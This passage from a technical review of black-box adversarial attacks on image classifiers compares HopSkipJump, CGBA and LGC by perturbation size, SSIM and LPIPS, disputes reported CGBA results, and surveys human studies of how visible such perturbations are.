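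The results after 2,500 queries are more useful because the two attacks' perturbations of the vision transformer's images are almost the same size, at about 3.6 grey levels for CGBA and 3.7 for LGC. LGC has an SSIM of 0.988 and an LPIPS of 0.027, while CGBA has 0.946 and 0.094. The same happens on VGG16 after 1,000 queries, where both attacks' perturbations have a median size of about 6 grey levels, but the average SSIM is 0.949 for LGC and 0.824 for CGBA. As with the adversarially trained transformer, the form of the changes must explain the gap.

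### CGBA did much worse than in its original tests

On ResNet-50, CGBA ends with twice as much noise as HopSkipJump. Reza and colleagues, who designed CGBA, found the opposite. The table compares the median L2 norms from the two papers after 10,000 queries. The targeted rows use CGBA-H, the version for targeted attacks.

| Test on ImageNet | HopSkipJump, Reza and colleagues | HopSkipJump, Khine and colleagues | CGBA or CGBA-H, Reza and colleagues | CGBA or CGBA-H, Khine and colleagues |
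|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 2.49 | 3.41 | 0.86 | 5.32 |
| VGG16, untargeted | 1.75 | 1.91 | 0.69 | 1.41 |
| Vision transformer, untargeted | 3.86 | 3.75 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 17.7 | 18.2 | 9.5 | 50.9 |
| VGG16, targeted | 15.6 | 12.5 | 7.8 | 28.7 |
| Vision transformer, targeted | 15.1 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 8.5 |

The HopSkipJump results agree to within about 40%. The CGBA results are close on the vision transformer, but on ResNet-50, Khine and colleagues' figures are five to six times as large.

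The settings don't explain this. Both papers start CGBA with 30 probes, use the same probe strength, and restrict the probes to the coarsest quarter of the waves along each axis (a reduction factor of 4). Khine and colleagues used 200 pictures instead of 1,000, but that is still far too many for chance to shift a median sixfold. The two groups might have used differently trained copies of ResNet-50, since PyTorch supplies more than one, but that difference would have to hurt CGBA much more than HopSkipJump, and it wouldn't explain the gap on VGG16. Another possibility is that Khine and colleagues ran CGBA incorrectly. Sun, whose own attack builds on CGBA, calls CGBA the state of the art, which fits the original ranking better.

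This affects Khine and colleagues' main claim about size, that LGC's targeted perturbations on ResNet-50 are six times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks. They compare LGC's average of 12.8 with CGBA's 77.9. The same table lists 50.4 for CGBA-H and 21.6 for HopSkipJump, the best of the other attacks, whose average is only 1.7 times LGC's. Reza and colleagues report a median of 9.5 for CGBA-H, which is lower than LGC's 11.2, although the photographs differ. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, LGC's median of 1.77 is about twice the 0.86 that Reza and colleagues report for CGBA. If CGBA had worked as well in Khine and colleagues' tests as in its original ones, the disagreement between L2 and the perceptual scores would probably have appeared on ResNet-50 too.

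The measures disagree in a different way on CGBA's targeted results on ResNet-50. Between 1,000 and 10,000 queries, the average perturbation shrank from 58 to 51 grey levels, but SSIM fell from 0.373 to 0.326 and LPIPS rose from 0.624 to 0.651. This is probably because noise gradually replaces the starting photograph, which has smooth areas, so the total change gets smaller while unnatural texture covers more of the picture.

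### What SSIM penalises

The SSIM formula can be rearranged to show why two perturbations of the same size get such different scores. Within one window, let $m$ be the average change and $v$ the variance of the change around that average. The window's MSE is then $m^2 + v$. Since $m = \mu_2 - \mu_1$ and $v = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\sigma_{12}$, the formula becomes

$$\text{SSIM} = \left(1 - \frac{m^2}{\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + C_1}\right)\left(1 - \frac{v}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + C_2}\right).$$

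SSIM splits the squared error into a shift in brightness and a variation within the window, and divides each by a different number. On the 0-to-1 scale, $C_1$ is 0.0001 and $C_2$ is 0.0009. The divisor for the brightness shift is about 0.5 in a mid-grey window, while the divisor for the variation can be as small as 0.0009 in a flat window.

The examples below all have an MSE of 0.001, which is 8 grey levels.

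| Change | $m^2$ | $v$ | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise on a flat patch | 0 | 0.001 | 0.47 |
| White noise on a textured patch with variance 0.02 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.98 |
| Uniform brightness shift on a flat mid-grey patch | 0.001 | 0 | 0.998 |

SSIM drops about 280 times as much for the noise on the flat patch as for the brightness shift. Blotches much wider than the SSIM window contribute mostly to $m^2$, so they lower SSIM only slightly.

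An attack can therefore raise its SSIM without weakening its noise. It can put the changes where the photograph already has texture, make them broader than the SSIM window, or pack them into a few windows, since a window that already scores low can't lose much more. Only putting the changes in texture clearly helps to hide them from a person. We can't tell from SSIM alone how much of LGC's advantage at equal L2 norm comes from that and how much from making the changes coarse.

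Khine and colleagues also report how often each attack succeeds while keeping SSIM or LPIPS within a set limit. For untargeted attacks, SSIM must be at least 0.99 or LPIPS at most 0.05. For targeted attacks on ordinary classifiers, the limits are mostly 0.75 and 0.3. Khine and colleagues call these limits rigorous, but an SSIM of 0.75 is barely above the 0.71 of the badly blurred boat photograph, so a targeted attack can meet that limit and still leave obvious damage.

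### LPIPS is harder on coarse noise

Comparing HopSkipJump with CGBA is a reasonable way to test whether LPIPS also favours coarse changes, since HopSkipJump's noise is white and CGBA's is mostly coarse. On four of the six classifiers, their untargeted perturbations have a similar average size after 1,000 queries.

| Classifier | Attack | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 12.7 | 0.801 | 0.198 |
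| | CGBA | 13.5 | 0.824 | 0.212 |
| DenseNet121, ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 20.1 | 0.674 | 0.287 |
| | CGBA | 22.8 | 0.694 | 0.336 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | HopSkipJump | 16.3 | 0.764 | 0.212 |
| | CGBA | 15.3 | 0.785 | 0.261 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | HopSkipJump | 16.7 | 0.755 | 0.219 |
| | CGBA | 15.6 | 0.786 | 0.262 |

CGBA has better SSIM and worse LPIPS in all four rows, whether its perturbation is slightly larger or slightly smaller. Each row averages over images with very different amounts of noise, so one row alone would be weak evidence, but the pattern is consistent. It also fits Garcia and colleagues' finding that LPIPS mostly rose when HopSkipJump searched a coarser grid.

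LPIPS therefore doesn't seem to share SSIM's tolerance of coarse noise. Although LPIPS has its own weaknesses, LGC's low LPIPS is better evidence of low visibility than its high SSIM, because broad blotches would not explain the low LPIPS.

LPIPS depends on an image-recognition network, and attacks are designed to disturb such networks. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) takes two altered versions of a reference picture and finds changes, too faint for people to see, that often switch which version a metric rates as closer to the reference. LPIPS can thus register a large difference where a person sees none. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) nevertheless uses LPIPS to limit how visible an attack may be, on the grounds that nobody can efficiently compute the true perceptual distance.

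LPIPS may also favour LGC's default VGG16 autoencoder, because researchers often compute LPIPS with a VGG network. In untargeted attacks on the vision transformer, switching to the ResNet-50 autoencoder nearly doubled LGC's LPIPS but raised the L2 norm by only 4%. The VGG16 decoder might produce changes that VGG-like features are insensitive to, or it might be the better decoder.

### Early tests with viewers

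Testing whether these scores track visibility requires human viewers. In *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked people to categorise small altered pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Pictures at the same L0, L2 or maximum-norm distance from the original could get different answers. But the study tested whether people could still name the object, and people usually notice a change long before it stops them from doing that.

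Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how strong a change to an image must be before people notice it. They recruited 68 workers on Mechanical Turk and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Each worker saw 299-pixel-wide photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and pressed a key to strengthen a change until the picture looked just noticeably different. They could return to the original at any time. Of the ten kinds of change for each photograph, two came from gradient attacks, PGD and the fast gradient sign method, and the researchers designed the other eight by hand.

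The L2 norm does not reliably measure visibility, because people notice some kinds of change at a much smaller L2 norm than others. On the macaw, the median L2 norm at which people noticed PGD noise was 1,049 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 2 grey levels. The median was about four times as high, at 4,402 or 8.5 grey levels, for a hand-made change that lowered the contrast of the whole picture by moving every colour value towards mid-grey by the same amount.

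In the panda results, people noticed 96 scattered pixels when all three colour values had changed by 31 grey levels, an L2 norm of 526. They noticed the noise of the fast gradient sign method at about 4 grey levels per value, an L2 norm of at least 2,060. The scattered pixels were therefore much easier to see than the noise at equal L2 norm. A square of 101 × 101 pixels became noticeable at 6 grey levels, while the same kind of change to the whole picture took 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square made it easier to notice. If so, edges would also make PAR's noisy patches easier to notice.

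Visibility also depended on where the changed pixels were. In the cat photograph, a change to the red values of 288 pixels became noticeable at 62 grey levels when the pixels were scattered, but at 37 when they were around the eyes. No norm can account for this difference, since both changes affect the same number of values.

SSIM and distances between a network's features also varied at the threshold. For the macaw, the feature distance was 13.6 for barely noticeable PGD noise but 1.8 for barely noticeable red dots. This supports the worry about LPIPS, although Sen and colleagues used a different measure, based only on the last hidden layer of one network. The 3-norm, which cubes the changes instead of squaring them, fitted best, but still poorly.

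These thresholds are much lower than the limit of 32 grey levels at which Sharma and colleagues had the impression that unmasked perturbations were imperceptible. Sen and colleagues' participants knew that the picture was changing and could switch between versions in the same place on the screen, which makes faint differences visible as flicker. Someone who sees the attacked picture once, without the original, would probably miss far more of these differences.

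*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) seems at first to contradict Sen and colleagues. Fezza's team applied six gradient-based attacks at five strengths to 12 ImageNet photographs, producing 360 pictures. Under controlled laboratory lighting, 18 people compared each picture with its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the average ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure put the pictures in the same order as the viewers.

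| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| MAD (Most Apparent Distortion) | 0.973 |
| L2 norm | 0.958 |
| PSNR | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| L0 norm | 0.915 |
| Maximum norm | 0.645 |

MAD is a quality score that treats faint and strong distortions differently. Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for measuring visibility, but their own results don't support this for the L2 norm, which ranked the pictures better than SSIM did. (PSNR gives the same figure because it is calculated from the L2 norm.)

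The two studies are compatible. Fezza and colleagues' pictures all came from gradient-based attacks and ranged from seemingly untouched to badly damaged, so they differed mainly in the amount of noise. Sen and colleagues compared different kinds of change near the limit of visibility. L2 is therefore a good guide to which of two similar noises is easier to see, such as HopSkipJump's after 1,000 and after 5,000 queries, but a poor one when one attack leaves grain and the other alters edges and shading, as with HopSkipJump and LGC.

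### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies confirm that the size of the changes to an image affects how visible they are. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a way to alter photographs of faces so that image generators can't learn to imitate the person. Twenty-six volunteers compared pairs of pictures side by side and said which one had noise, or that both were the same. The volunteers did no better than chance when the changes were limited to 4 grey levels.

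Attacks with the same size limit can differ widely in how visible they are. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tests attacks on models that process both pictures and text. Ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks with the same maximum-norm limit of 16 grey levels, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and about 30% from each of two versions of M-Attack. All 40 pictures had been attacked and everyone had to pick half, so the four percentages had to average 50% however visible the noise was. The 30% therefore doesn't measure how often people would notice M-Attack's noise.

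In a separate test, people labelled single pictures as altered or clean, and half of the pictures were clean. They caught 42% of M-Attack-V2's pictures at a limit of 16 grey levels and 27.4% at a limit of 8. These figures are hard to interpret without the share of clean pictures that people wrongly called altered, since someone guessing would catch some attacks by luck.

*IAP* (2025) gives the strongest evidence that an attacker can make changes less visible by choosing where to put them and how strong to make them. Its attack alters one patch of a picture, with both the location and the change chosen partly to keep the patch hard to see. In a test, 28 people with a background in machine learning saw the altered pictures beside the clean ones. Their average detection rate was 4.2%, against 94.5% for a rival patch attack.

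The largest study, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), tested attacks that change a picture's content or colours instead of adding noise. Three of the attacks changed colours and three used diffusion models. The study collected about 34,600 ratings from 346 people. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

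Fazlija and colleagues point out that failing to find a difference doesn't prove an attack invisible, because a small or careless study would often find none either. They therefore used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data rule out a gap of more than 0.2 points, in either direction, between the average ratings of real and attacked pictures. All six attacks failed. The target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which probably forced the attacks to make larger changes than an ordinary network would have. Still, the result shows that people can spot an attack that leaves no grain. Fazlija and colleagues also note that many papers on such attacks rely on automated scores alone, including Na and colleagues' paper on Latent-HSJA. Khine and colleagues likewise report no test with viewers.

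None of these studies tested the noise of the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump or CGBA, or the changes made by LGC, at any number of queries. The closest attack they tested is SemanticAdv, a colour attack in *SCOOTER* that shifts a picture's hue and saturation. An attacker could do this by trial and error using only labels, but it adds no noise.

Sen and colleagues' thresholds of 2 to 4 grey levels for gradient noise can be used to estimate roughly how visible the pixel-wise attacks are. In the three tests in the first table, HopSkipJump leaves noise of 11 to 19 grey levels after 1,000 queries and CGBA leaves 9 to 15, which an attentive viewer who has the original would almost certainly notice. After 10,000 queries they leave between 1 and 6, which ranges from below the thresholds to above them. The same estimate can't be made for LGC, because its changes follow the photograph's own content and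 nobody has measured how large such changes can be before people see them.
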